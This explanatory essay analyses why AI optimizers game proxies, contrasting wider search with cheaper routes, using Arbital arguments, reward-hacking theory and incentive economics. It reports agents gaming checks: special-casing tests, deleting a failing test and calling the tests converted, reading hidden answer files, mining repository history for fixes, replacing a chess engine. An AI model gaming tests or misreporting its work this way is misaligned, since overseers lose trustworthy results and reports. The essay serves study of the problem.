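# Why optimizers game proxies: finding more routes or finding cheaper ones

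## Two explanations for leaving the intended route

Gaming a proxy means raising a measured quantity without advancing the purpose of measuring it. A teacher games test scores by altering the marks. An AI system games an automatic check by passing it without doing the work, which AI researchers mostly call reward hacking, specification gaming or cheating. A common worry is that gaming gets worse as optimizers get stronger. People tend to give two reasons together: a stronger optimizer finds more ways to game, and gaming takes less effort than honest work. Either claim could be true without the other.

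Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run commands, has to fix a function that merges overlapping date ranges. The function fails three of its twelve tests, and the agent gets a reward if all twelve pass. It could correct the logic that mishandles ranges sharing an endpoint. It could also add a few lines that recognise the inputs of the three failing tests and return the expected answers. All twelve tests would pass either way, but only the corrected logic would also merge ranges that share an endpoint and aren't in the tests.

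The *proxy* is the measured quantity whose increase earns the reward, here the number of passing tests. The *goal* is what the designer wants the proxy to stand for, here a function that works. A *route* is any way of raising the proxy. Correcting the logic is the *intended route* because it raises the proxy by advancing the goal. Special-casing the tests is an *off-path route* (AI papers often call it an exploit) because it raises the proxy without advancing the goal. *Gaming* is taking an off-path route, and the *gaming rate* is the share of attempts in which an optimizer does so.

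Agents do this in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes an agent that had to update a set of integration tests, deleted one that kept failing, and reported the tests as converted. A bad product can also score well without gaming. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, one generated program passed 97% of its validation tests and none of the held-out ones, but deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the agent had built features that worked individually but failed in combination, which is closer to following the intended route without finishing it.

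### Goodhart's law and its causal form

The general observation is older than AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) paraphrases Marilyn Strathern's shorter 1997 version as saying that a measure of success stops being a good measure once it becomes the target. The same paper retells the story of colonial Hanoi, where the French administration paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed more.

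Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The relevant one here is causal, in which a correlate of the goal stops tracking the goal once someone acts on the correlate directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run long, optimizing for length produces longer answers with no more information. In the purest case, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, someone sets the measure directly and changes nothing else. Special-casing tests is similar. When a programmer has tried to write a function that merges date ranges, passing the tests is good evidence that the function is correct, because its correctness is what makes it pass. A special-cased function passes because it was written to return the outputs the tests expect, so its passing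 is very weak evidence that it merges date ranges correctly.

So the causal form of the law gives a reason to expect that off-path routes exist. It does not settle whether an optimizer will take one. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, have a small model that makes the point exactly. Read X as practice, Y as skill and Z as some visible sign of skill. Practice raises skill, skill raises the sign, and an employer scores applicants on the sign alone. An applicant can change X, Z or both, and picks the changes that maximise

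score − cost, where cost = ½ aᵀCa,

with a the pair of changes (to X and to Z) and C a matrix of cost terms whose determinant is 1. The best response is to change X by −C₁₂ and Z by C₁₁, and average skill then changes by −C₁₂. If C₁₂ is negative, practising and showing off together cost less than showing off alone, and applicants become more skilled even though the employer rewards a mere symptom. If C₁₂ is zero or positive, they don't, and Miller and colleagues class the response as gaming. The proxy and the causal graph are the same in both cases. The applicants also know every action open to them, so costs do all the deciding.

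### The availability claim and the cost claim

The *availability claim* is that an optimizer with stronger search finds more routes. Stronger search increases *search breadth*, the number of candidate routes the optimizer considers before it acts. Rogero (2026) writes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models "unlock more ways to cheat" on hard tasks. *Availability* means that the optimizer can both find a route and carry it out. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. This route would not have been available to an agent that thought of it but could not write the exploits.

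The *cost claim* is that off-path routes have a lower *cost* (the effort, time, compute or expected penalty a route takes) than the intended route for the same gain in the proxy. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives a clear example. The task was to extract certain identifiers from a 50 MB service log, which takes roughly eight tool calls if the agent parses and filters the log. In one run, OpenAI's o3 listed the directory, found a metadata file that held the answers, and copied them out, all in two calls.

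That run fits both claims because o3 had to look in the directory, and what it found there took little effort to use. This is a problem with relying on single cases. Thaman also combines the two ideas when summarizing earlier work, writing that whether an agent takes an exploit depends on how complex the exploit is relative to the honest solution and on the agent's ability to search.

The date-range function can pull the claims apart. Suppose the bug is a "less than" that should be "less than or equal to", and the tests sit outside the folder the agents work in. A weaker agent reads only the function. A stronger one also goes through the repository's history and the settings of the program that runs the tests, and discovers two ways to force a pass, each needing a dozen careful edits. Stronger search has enlarged the set of routes, as the availability claim has it, yet every off-path route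 costs more than the honest fix. If the stronger agent cares about effort, it changes one character and stops. (It might still game if it ignored effort, or if a forced pass scored higher than an honest one.)

Suppose instead that the tests are visible and an honest repair requires rewriting two hundred lines. Both agents see that they could special-case the tests in three lines. The cost claim is true here, but the availability claim is false because a wider search gives neither agent a new option. If the agents game the tests at different rates, the difference comes from how they choose between the options they have.

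The claim that an agent games a proxy because the exploit takes less effort than honest work compares two routes for a single agent. Stronger agents usually need less effort for honest work too, so the claim explains why they would game more only if something else is also true, for instance that the effort needed for the exploit falls faster, or that stronger agents get harder tasks.

### Finding a route and choosing it

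An optimizer cannot take a route that it has not found. The gaming rate therefore splits into two factors:

gaming rate = P(the optimizer finds an off-path route) × P(it chooses that route, given that it has found it)

or P(find) × P(choose | find) for short. Suppose a weaker agent finds an off-path route in 40% of attempts and takes it in a quarter of those. Its gaming rate is 10%. A stronger agent with a gaming rate of 20% might find a route in 80% of attempts and still take it a quarter of the time, or it might find one no more often than before and take it half the time. The rate alone cannot distinguish these. *Disclosure* can, at least in principle. It means showing the optimizer the off-path route so that it need not discover it, which sets P(find) to one, provided that the optimizer can also carry the route out. After disclosure the agent that merely searched better would game in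 25% of attempts, exactly like the weaker agent, and the agent that chose differently would game in 50%.

Published gaming rates are products of this kind. In a December 2026 comparison by the AI security start-up Gray Swan, rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A model with a low rate may seldom find off-path routes, or it may find many and not take them.

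An agent's record sometimes shows the two stages separately. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games, and planted each answer in a hidden file. The models that opened the file often took several games to do so, and after that they almost always opened it again. This looks like a low P(find) at first and then a P(choose | find) close to one. It isn't proof, because an agent that noticed the file in game two but didn't open it until game six would produce the same data, and repetition may partly be habit. Two of the five models showed no gaming in this setting, and they may never have found the file or may have declined to read it.

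Effort spent discovering a route counts toward P(find), and cost begins only once the optimizer has found the route. A learning system that does not plan "finds" a route by hitting on it during training, often by accident, after which the reward strengthens it. The formula does not make the factors independent. An agent that has found ten off-path routes can pick the cheapest, so wider search may raise P(choose | find) as well.

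P(choose | find) depends on the effort a route takes and also on *willingness*, which is how ready an optimizer is to use an off-path route it has found, apart from that effort. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted optional shortcuts in data-modelling tasks and ran each task with and without a rule against relying on such shortcuts, keeping the data and shortcuts the same. GPT-5.4's gaming rate fell from 62% to 38% under the rule. Since the rule made neither route shorter, the drop suggests a change in willingness. The average drop across seven agents was only about 6 percentage points, however, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gamed more often under the rule. The rule also named kinds of shortcut, so it may have alerted the agents to some of the shortcuts it forbade.

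Expected penalties are harder to tell from willingness. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The newer model may have expected a penalty for cheating under observation, or the line may have made it less willing to cheat. The result fits either explanation, and it comes from one environment and a couple of days' work.

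There is a related choice about how to enter an aversion to gaming that training has instilled. One option is to treat it as a cost. The agent then takes the off-path route when

effort of the off-path route + aversion < effort of the intended route.

The other option is to keep willingness as a separate multiplier, w, between zero and one:

P(choose | find) = w × P(the off-path route is cheaper).

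The two versions can fit the same data on easy tasks but predict different behavior on hard ones. If aversion is a fixed penalty, an agent that never games on easy tasks will start once honest work becomes hard enough to outweigh the penalty. If aversion is instead a multiplier of 0.1, the agent takes an off-path route in at most a tenth of the cases where it has found one, however hard the honest work gets.

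The distinction between finding and choosing a route matters for reducing gaming because the usual remedies act on different factors. Closing exploits acts on availability. Thaman compared an ordinary test environment with a hardened one, which had stricter checks and fewer readable files, and gaming fell from 6.5% to 0.8% with no significant loss in task success. Thaman describes hardening as making exploits more complex, which would put it under cost. That description fits some of the measures, but in the log task hardening removed the metadata directory altogether, which is better described as making a route unavailable than as raising its cost.

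Closing exploits does not necessarily change what an agent would do if it found another. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier coding models problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover it, searching the repository's history for the official fix, then the version-control system's underlying storage, then the whole filesystem for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. Counting only successful exploits would have shown no gaming. The attempts clustered on the hardest problems, which suggests that the difficulty of honest work contributed to them.

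Making honest work easier or penalties larger instead affects which route the agent chooses. In the date-range task, the designer could leave the tests where they are and break the two-hundred-line rewrite into small repairs, so that special-casing saves almost no work. Any agent could still find the exploit, and this remedy works only to the extent that effort and penalties influence the agent's choice. Hiding the tests works only until the agent finds another way to force a pass, and how soon that happens depends on how widely it searches.

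## The view that wider search does the work

Hiding the tests closes the one exploit the designer knew about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI alignment, argued in the mid-2010s that repairs like this keep failing as an AI searches more widely. His argument appears in linked articles on Arbital, a wiki for explaining technical subjects. Some steps in it assume only that the AI has more options. Others also assume that the new options score better or take less effort, and Yudkowsky doesn't always distinguish the two kinds of step.

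### Patches and the routes they miss

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* has a story in which programmers give an AI the aim of producing human happiness. While the AI is weak it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers add computing power, and it starts planning to administer heroin. They subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI gives people heroin. Slightly smarter, it moves on to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on the banned list, then to building a separate machine to administer the heroin, then to paying humans to do it, and then to an advertising campaign for voluntary use. The programmers penalize each of these in turn. After the last penalty the AI goes back to the garbage, and all seems well until it gets smarter again and thinks of altering people's brains directly. The story's refrain is "New options enter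 its policy space." (A *policy* is a complete rule for what to do in each situation, and the policy space is the set of policies the AI can consider.)

Yudkowsky expects this pattern only under certain conditions. The AI must be searching for whatever raises its score, so that if the designer blocks one route, the search can find a similar one. The designer must also lack an exact specification of what they value. A chess program doesn't need endless patching because its programmers can define a win exactly. And the domain must be rich, which *Rich domain* defines partly as being too large and irregular for people to search all the best strategies. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, because someone who bans the centre square can check the other eight and be sure that none of them is equivalent to it.

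Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that nobody sensible would build a system that maximizes something minus a list of ad hoc penalties, because the design "looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky replied that advanced systems would probably end up maximizing something over a rich space whatever their designers intended. The pattern occurs at least on a small scale, since the coding models that Gui cut off from the official fix tried one unblocked route after another.

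### When the new options also have to score better

A larger set of options doesn't by itself move the AI from jokes to heroin. Heroin also has to score higher than jokes. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* makes this condition explicit. Let U be the proxy and V the goal. The designer considers a set of policies Π_N, works out that π₁ has the highest expected U among them, and approves because π₁ is also good for V. The AI searches a set Π_M, which contains π₁ and also a policy π₀ that the designer never considered, with

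E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁],

and π₀ does much less for V, or harms it. That π₀ is in Π_M at all is a matter of availability. The inequality is a separate assumption about scores.

Yudkowsky's example is a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gains in compressing sensory data. Schmidhuber expected such an AI to do science and make art, since both reveal patterns. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that it would build devices that encrypt long runs of ones or zeros and then reveal the key. Each key would make an apparently random stream trivially compressible, and the AI could repeat this forever. The example is convincing because the trick plainly gives more compression for the effort than studying physics does. But that is close to the claim that optimizers find cheaper routes, since a route that yields more of the proxy for the same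 effort is cheaper.

Arbital's *Edge instantiation* offers a reason to expect the inequality to hold in general, and Yudkowsky credits the idea partly to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. If an AI has a fixed amount of matter and a score that counts smiling faces, it gets the most faces by making each one as small as possible, so the highest-scoring solution is a mass of molecular smileys. Yudkowsky says that ambiguity alone would not produce this. If "smile" were only vague, an AI might pick some odd example at random, whereas he claims "a systematic tendency for the highest-scoring solution to occupy an extreme edge". This is an argument about scores under scarcity, and he more or less says so in Arbital's *Context disaster*, where he describes the molecular smileys as "the most efficient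 way to produce smiles".

The argument is weaker when the proxy has a maximum score. A genuine repair of the date-range function passes all twelve tests, so special-casing cannot score higher. Yudkowsky anticipates a version of this objection. He imagines an AI that earns 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, and points out that it could still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building copies of itself to keep refilling the cauldron. This reasoning holds for an agent that maximizes the probability of success regardless of effort. For an agent that tries to limit effort, the gain of 0.09 percentage points would have to be worth the work of building the copies. With a pass-or-fail proxy, then, the choice between routes has to depend on the chance of passing or the effort involved, and finding more routes doesn't determine which route these favor.

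### When more options are enough

Another argument for the step about scores assumes much less. *Goodhart's Curse* is Yudkowsky's name for what happens when an optimizer picks the option with the highest proxy value and the proxy contains errors. Even if the errors average zero, the winner is likely to have a large positive error. Suppose that each option's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error, both drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the optimizer takes the best-scoring of 10 options, the proxy overstates the winner's value by about 1.1 on average. If it takes the best of 1,000, the overstatement is about 2.3. The extra options are no worse and no cheaper than the original ones, so the wider search alone roughly doubles the gap between proxy and goal.

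However, the winner's true value in this example also rises, from about 1.1 to about 2.3. That is less than its score, but the designer is still better off with the wider search. For the wider search to make the outcome worse, there must be another factor, such as much larger errors among the extreme options or new options that are disproportionately bad.

In Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative*, Yudkowsky suggests that people search mainly among policies they would like. Someone trying to open a stuck jar, for example, doesn't consider dynamite. People may also check that a policy they like raises the proxy but forget to ask whether another raises it more. If so, the policies missing from a designer's list would be disproportionately ones the designer would hate, and an AI that searches beyond the list would find many of them.

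That would explain why designers are surprised, but not why a stronger AI would game more than a weaker one, since human distaste doesn't limit a weaker AI's search either. Patching can make the difference. *Context disaster* uses the label "More possibilities, more problems" for the case where an AI's best policy in a narrow set Π₁ is good for V but its best policy in a wider set Π₂ is bad for V. Suppose the designers watch a weak AI and patch every exploit it uses. The exploits that survive are the ones the weak AI didn't find. A stronger AI that searches further will then game more, even if the surviving exploits take as much effort as the patched ones and the two AIs are equally willing to use what they find.

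I think this is the strongest form of the view, because it doesn't require exploits to take less effort or the AI's willingness to use them to change. The surviving exploits must still be good enough for the AI to prefer them to honest work, but that was already true of the exploits the designers patched.

Search breadth differs from intelligence in this argument. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an AI could search a part of the space that humans find difficult while being less competent than a human overall. A fairly weak system that tries strange things could therefore find exploits that a stronger but more conventional one would miss.

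### Hackability and larger policy sets

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the part of this argument about opportunity a precise form. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under two reward functions, such as a proxy and the designer's true reward. The two reward functions are *hackable* relative to a set of policies Π, in a given environment, if Π contains policies π and π′ with

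J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A pair of reward functions that is hackable on one set stays hackable on every larger set, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose π and π′ are in Π and satisfy the two inequalities.
2. If Π⁺ contains everything in Π, then π and π′ are in Π⁺ as well, and the inequalities still hold because they do not depend on the set.

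So giving the optimizer more options never removes an opportunity for hacking, in this sense, but it can create one. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, and the proxy counts only the attic. Suppose the robot can clean nothing, the attic alone, or the whole house. The proxy scores are 0, 1 and 1, and the true values are 0, 1 and 3, so the proxy and the owner don't rank any two options in opposite orders. Now let the robot also clean the bedroom and kitchen without the attic. This option has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 2. The proxy ranks it below cleaning the attic alone, but the owner ranks it above, so the reward functions are now hackable.

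But nothing has gone wrong with the robot. The new option is good, but the proxy undervalues it, so a robot that maximizes the proxy would never choose it. The definition is symmetric, so it counts this case the same as the dangerous one, in which a new option scores well and does harm. Skalse and colleagues write that a dishwashing agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning its task, so a policy that would do so and earn a low proxy reward is not much of a worry. They suggest that future work should weight hackability by the probability that optimization encounters the policies concerned. That probability is much closer to P(find) than membership of Π is.

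Their main theorem concerns sets of policies that have some volume, meaning that the set includes a policy together with every slight adjustment of its action probabilities. On any such set, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Roughly, this is because a policy's value is linear in how often it leads to each state and action, so unless two reward functions point in the same direction, some small adjustment raises the policy's value under one and lowers it under the other. The theorem still applies when only policies that score nearly as well as the best one are considered, since those also form a set with volume.

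For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small missing condition, that the policies' average visits to states and actions must not all lie on one line. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition "particularly strict" and obtains one of its guarantees by comparing only two policies, the best one under its repaired reward and a reference policy.

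The theorem is unhelpful for comparing weaker and stronger optimizers. If both can make small adjustments to their action probabilities in every state, almost any imperfect proxy is hackable for both. Hackability is a yes-or-no property, so it does not reflect whether a larger set of policies contains many more off-path routes, or much more harmful ones.

A larger set of options also doesn't guarantee that the optimizer behaves worse. As Skalse and colleagues put it, "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking." The highest attainable proxy score can't fall when the set grows, but the true reward at that maximum can rise or fall, since the new options may include an honest route that scores higher on the proxy than an old exploit.

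### Experiments that gave agents more power

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how more capable agents behave when trained on imperfect proxies. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, in four simulated environments: traffic control, a city's COVID restrictions, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They built nine proxies across these environments. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one measure with another, and one covered only part of a road network. They trained agents on each proxy and then measured the true reward.

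The paper defines optimization power as "the effective search space of policies", so it looks like a direct test of the availability claim. Its experiments vary optimization power in four ways.

| What they varied | Where | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 | all four environments | mostly rose | fell for 5 of the 9 proxies |
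| Number of training steps | Riverraid | rose | rose, then fell |
| Precision of actions | traffic | roughly flat | fell |
| Quality of observations | COVID | no clear change | fell slightly |

For four of the nine proxies, the true reward fell sharply at some network size, and the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. The clearest case involves cars merging onto a highway, where the goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the car they controlled with only a slight delay to the others. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, leaving the people in it stuck there. This raised the average speed because the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down.

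Stopping a car takes very little network capacity, so the larger networks' exploit may have been available to the smaller ones too. For this task, Pan and colleagues chose as their trusted, well-behaved policy a network with one hidden layer of four units, and even a network that small could surely output "brake" in every situation. If so, the smaller agents either never reached the exploit in training or reached it and moved away again. The experiment does not show which. Pan and colleagues could have tested this by starting a small network from the stopped-car policy and continuing to train it, but they did not. If the network kept the car on the ramp, the small networks' difficulty was in finding the exploit. If it went back to merging, the explanation would have to be something about how small networks learn.

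Changing the precision of actions comes closest to changing only which actions are available. Each acceleration was rounded to the nearest multiple of some step size. Halving the step keeps every old action and adds new ones in between, as in the proof about larger sets. With finer steps, the true reward fell but the proxy reward barely changed. This doesn't fit well with the idea that wider search does harm by finding routes that score higher on the proxy.

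Better observations also enlarge the set of policies in a sense, since an agent can always ignore extra information. But they also make it easier to do the task as intended, so varying them doesn't isolate the effect of having more policies available. More training doesn't change which policies the network can represent. It gives the agent more chances to find an exploit, but it also strengthens any exploit the agent has already found, so it affects both which exploits the agent finds and which it chooses.

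In some of these environments the larger agents didn't need a new kind of route. In the insulin task they gave more insulin than smaller agents did, which reduced the patient's risk further. The proxy measured only risk, and the true reward measured only expected cost. With insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, the safer treatment was more expensive for the patient, so the larger agents' higher proxy scores came with lower true reward.

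Extra capability can also give agents legitimate ways to raise a proxy, as it did in Riverraid. One proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, so they survived longer and collected points at checkpoints, which raised both rewards. But some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, and they earned a high proxy reward for doing nothing.

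The sharp thresholds may sometimes mark the moment an agent discovers a new route. An agent that already knew two routes could also switch suddenly, if its skill at both improves smoothly and one overtakes the other. Pan and colleagues did not vary the effort that different routes take, so we can't tell from their results how much of the change a difference in effort might explain.

### Known routes that go unused

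The main objection to the wider-search view is that an agent may know about an off-path route and not use it. Some models ignore exploits that researchers have pointed out to them. If finding a route were the whole explanation, every capable agent would game the proxy once it was told about an exploit.

The reply is that an agent can't use a route it hasn't found, and in some reinforcement-learning runs the agent never games the proxy because it never finds the exploit. In the earlier formula, the gaming rate can't exceed P(find). If an agent finds an off-path route in 5% of attempts, it games in at most 5% of them, however little effort the route takes and however willing the agent is. If a later agent games in 20%, it must find a route in at least 20%, so P(find) has at least quadrupled. When P(find) is already high, better search can add little. An agent that finds a route in 90% of attempts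 could raise its gaming rate by at most a ninth through better search alone.

A 2025 forum post, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, applies the reply to language models. It describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, told to beat a powerful chess engine, sometimes replaced the engine with a dummy version or overwrote the board with a winning position. According to the post, many recent exploits would have been too difficult for models from before 2024 "even if they had been inclined to attempt them". The author therefore expects gaming to jump when models become able to carry them out, and leaves open what further gains in capability would do.

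The post also offers a rival explanation, that reinforcement learning has made models more persistent and more inclined to think about how they will be evaluated. Persistence may increase gaming partly by widening the search, even though it sounds like a change in how models choose, because an agent that keeps trying after its honest attempts fail will consider more routes.

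## The view that lower cost does the work

Persistence can widen a search only if there are routes left to find. Economists who study incentive pay usually assume that there are none. The agent in their models knows from the start every action it can take, what each one costs, and how each one affects its pay. If such an agent games the pay scheme, costs and rewards have to explain why, since it has nothing to search for.

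### Pay for several tasks

In a *principal-agent model*, a principal (such as an employer) pays an agent to act but can't fully observe what the agent does. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the agent has several activities. The agent chooses how much effort to put into each, bears a cost that depends on the combination of efforts, and receives a wage that rises linearly with the measured results.

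Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills on the test. That would distort teaching, but it isn't quite gaming, because the basic skills are part of what schools want. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a cruder response. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students in geography classes the answers to statewide tests to get a better performance rating.

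How far a reward shifts effort depends on how the activities interact in the agent's costs. Suppose the agent's cost depends only on total effort, so an hour on one activity costs the same as an hour on another. A homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and a careless job is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all the contractor's effort away from the details. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in this case is a fixed wage, assuming the contractor will do some work willingly without a bonus. But if activities support each other, as when teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach harder ones, the case for rewarding test scores gets stronger.

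### An example in which gaming costs more

In the contractor's case the two activities are equally costly. A small model of the same kind shows what happens when gaming is the costlier one. Let a₁ be honest effort and a₂ effort spent on gaming. Each unit of either raises the proxy by one, so the proxy is a₁ + a₂, but only a₁ serves the goal. The agent earns b for each unit of the proxy and chooses a₁ and a₂ to maximise

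b(a₁ + a₂) − (a₁² + k·a₂²)/2.

The second term is the agent's cost, and k is the cost of gaming relative to honest work. A little more honest effort earns b per unit and costs a₁ per unit, so the agent stops at a₁ = b. A little more gaming also earns b per unit but costs k·a₂, so the agent stops at a₂ = b/k. Gaming therefore accounts for 1/(1 + k) of the rise in the proxy.

| Relative cost of gaming, k | Pay per unit, b | Honest effort, a₁ | Gaming, a₂ | Gaming's share |
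|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

With k = 4, raising the proxy by a given amount costs four times as much through gaming alone as through honest work alone. The agent still gets a fifth of its proxy gain from gaming, because each further unit of either activity costs more than the one before. At b = 1, the last bit of honest effort costs 1 per unit, while the first bit of gaming costs almost nothing. Mixing the two raises the proxy by 1.25 at a cost of 0.625, while the same rise from honest work alone would cost about 0.78.

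So an agent can use an off-path route that takes more effort overall than the intended one, as long as the first steps of gaming take less effort than the last steps of honest work. The same thing can happen with whole tasks. Suppose the three failing tests of the date-range function fail for separate reasons, and the honest repairs take 2, 5 and 8 edits, while special-casing takes 6 edits per test. Repairing all three honestly takes 15 edits, and special-casing all three takes 18. Repairing the first two honestly and special-casing the third takes 13, which is the fewest edits that will pass all three tests.

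In the model, gaming's share changes only if k changes. Doubling b doubles both honest effort and gaming, so the share stays at 20%. Greater general competence also leaves the share unchanged. If it halves the agent's cost for both activities, for example, the agent does twice as much of each.

The constant share depends on the first bit of gaming costing almost nothing. Suppose each unit of gaming also has a constant cost f, such as an expected penalty. The agent then games only if b is greater than f, and it chooses a₂ = (b − f)/k. With f = 1 and k = 4, the agent does not game at b = 1. Gaming supplies 11% of the gain at b = 2 and about 16% at b = 4. In this version, higher stakes increase gaming's share of the gain even though no route has become cheaper and the agent has discovered no new ones.

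The model also illustrates a result from Baker (1992), *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*. Baker showed that contracts that reward something other than the principal's own objective generally don't provide the ideal incentives, even for an agent that is indifferent to risk. Suppose each unit of honest effort is worth 1 to the principal. If gaming were impossible, the ideal pay would be b = 1. With gaming at k = 4 and no flat charge, the value of the honest effort minus the agent's total costs is highest at b = 0.8. A principal who knows about the gaming would therefore weaken the incentive and accept less honest work.

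### Costs that rise in proportion to use

The mixture disappears if costs don't rise with use. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, compared the two cases for an agent that must raise its score by a fixed amount to pass. If cost is proportional to effort, the agent can always do best by changing a single feature, the one that adds most to the score per unit of cost. If cost depends instead on efforts raised to a power p greater than 1, the agent works on every feature that helps, putting into each an effort proportional to

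(contribution to the score / cost)^(1/(p − 1)).

When contributions are equal and the costs are 1 and 4, p = 2 gives the same split as the quadratic example, with 20% of the effort going to gaming. That share rises to a third at p = 3 and falls to about one in a million at p = 1.1.

The cost claim therefore holds fully when costs are proportional to use. If a unit of honest progress costs 1 and a unit of gaming costs 1.01, an agent does only honest work, but it switches entirely to gaming if the cost of gaming falls to 0.99. A tiny change in relative cost can thus look like a change in the agent's character. Many software tasks are closer to this case than to the quadratic one, because an agent that has found an edit that passes every test gains nothing from making half of it.

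### When an evaluation rule can induce honest effort

The models so far have a single proxy, but an evaluator can often measure several things and choose how to weigh them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out exactly when an evaluator can choose a rule that makes the agent put its effort where the evaluator wants it. In their model, the agent divides a fixed amount of effort among actions. The actions raise measured features, such as test and homework scores, and the evaluator sees only the features.

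Some mixes of actions raise all the features at least as much as one hour of the intended action does. Let κ be the smallest number of hours that any such mix requires. κ can't be more than 1, because an hour of the intended action is itself such a mix. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a rule can make the agent spend all its time on the intended action if and only if κ = 1. If κ is less than 1, the agent can replace each hour of the intended action with κ hours of another mix, keep all its features at least as high, and use the time left over to raise them further. No rule that rewards higher features can prevent this. If κ is 1, a weighted sum of the features is enough, and the proof gives a way to compute the weights. A similar condition covers cases where the evaluator wants a mix of several actions.

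In their classroom example, an hour of studying adds 2 units to the effective effort behind both the test score and the homework score. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 units for the test alone, and an hour of looking up homework answers adds 3 for the homework alone. Cheating therefore raises either score more per hour than studying does. But matching one hour of study takes two-thirds of an hour of cheating on the test and the same on the homework, or 1⅓ hours in all, so κ = 1 and the teacher can get the student to study. If scores rise in proportion to effort, any grading scheme that gives the test between a third and two-thirds of the weight will achieve this. With equal weights, for example, an hour of study adds 2 to the grade and an hour of cheating adds 1.5, but if the teacher grades on the test alone, the student will only cheat.

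If cheating added 5 units per hour instead of 3, the student could replace an hour of study with 0.8 hours of cheating, and no weighting would prevent it. Whether gaming is worthwhile depends on the effort needed to game all the measures together. Gaming can take less effort than honest work on each measure taken alone, yet more effort overall when honest work raises several measures at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a similar example of a restaurant that could pay for good reviews or pay people to check in at its premises, while better food would improve both its ratings and its visitor numbers.

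### Changing features to pass a classifier

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier that either accepts or rejects, and a Contestant, who sees the classifier and may change their own features before it is applied. Acceptance scores +1 and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected gains 2 by getting accepted. That Contestant makes the lowest-cost change that leads to acceptance if it costs less than 2, and otherwise changes nothing.

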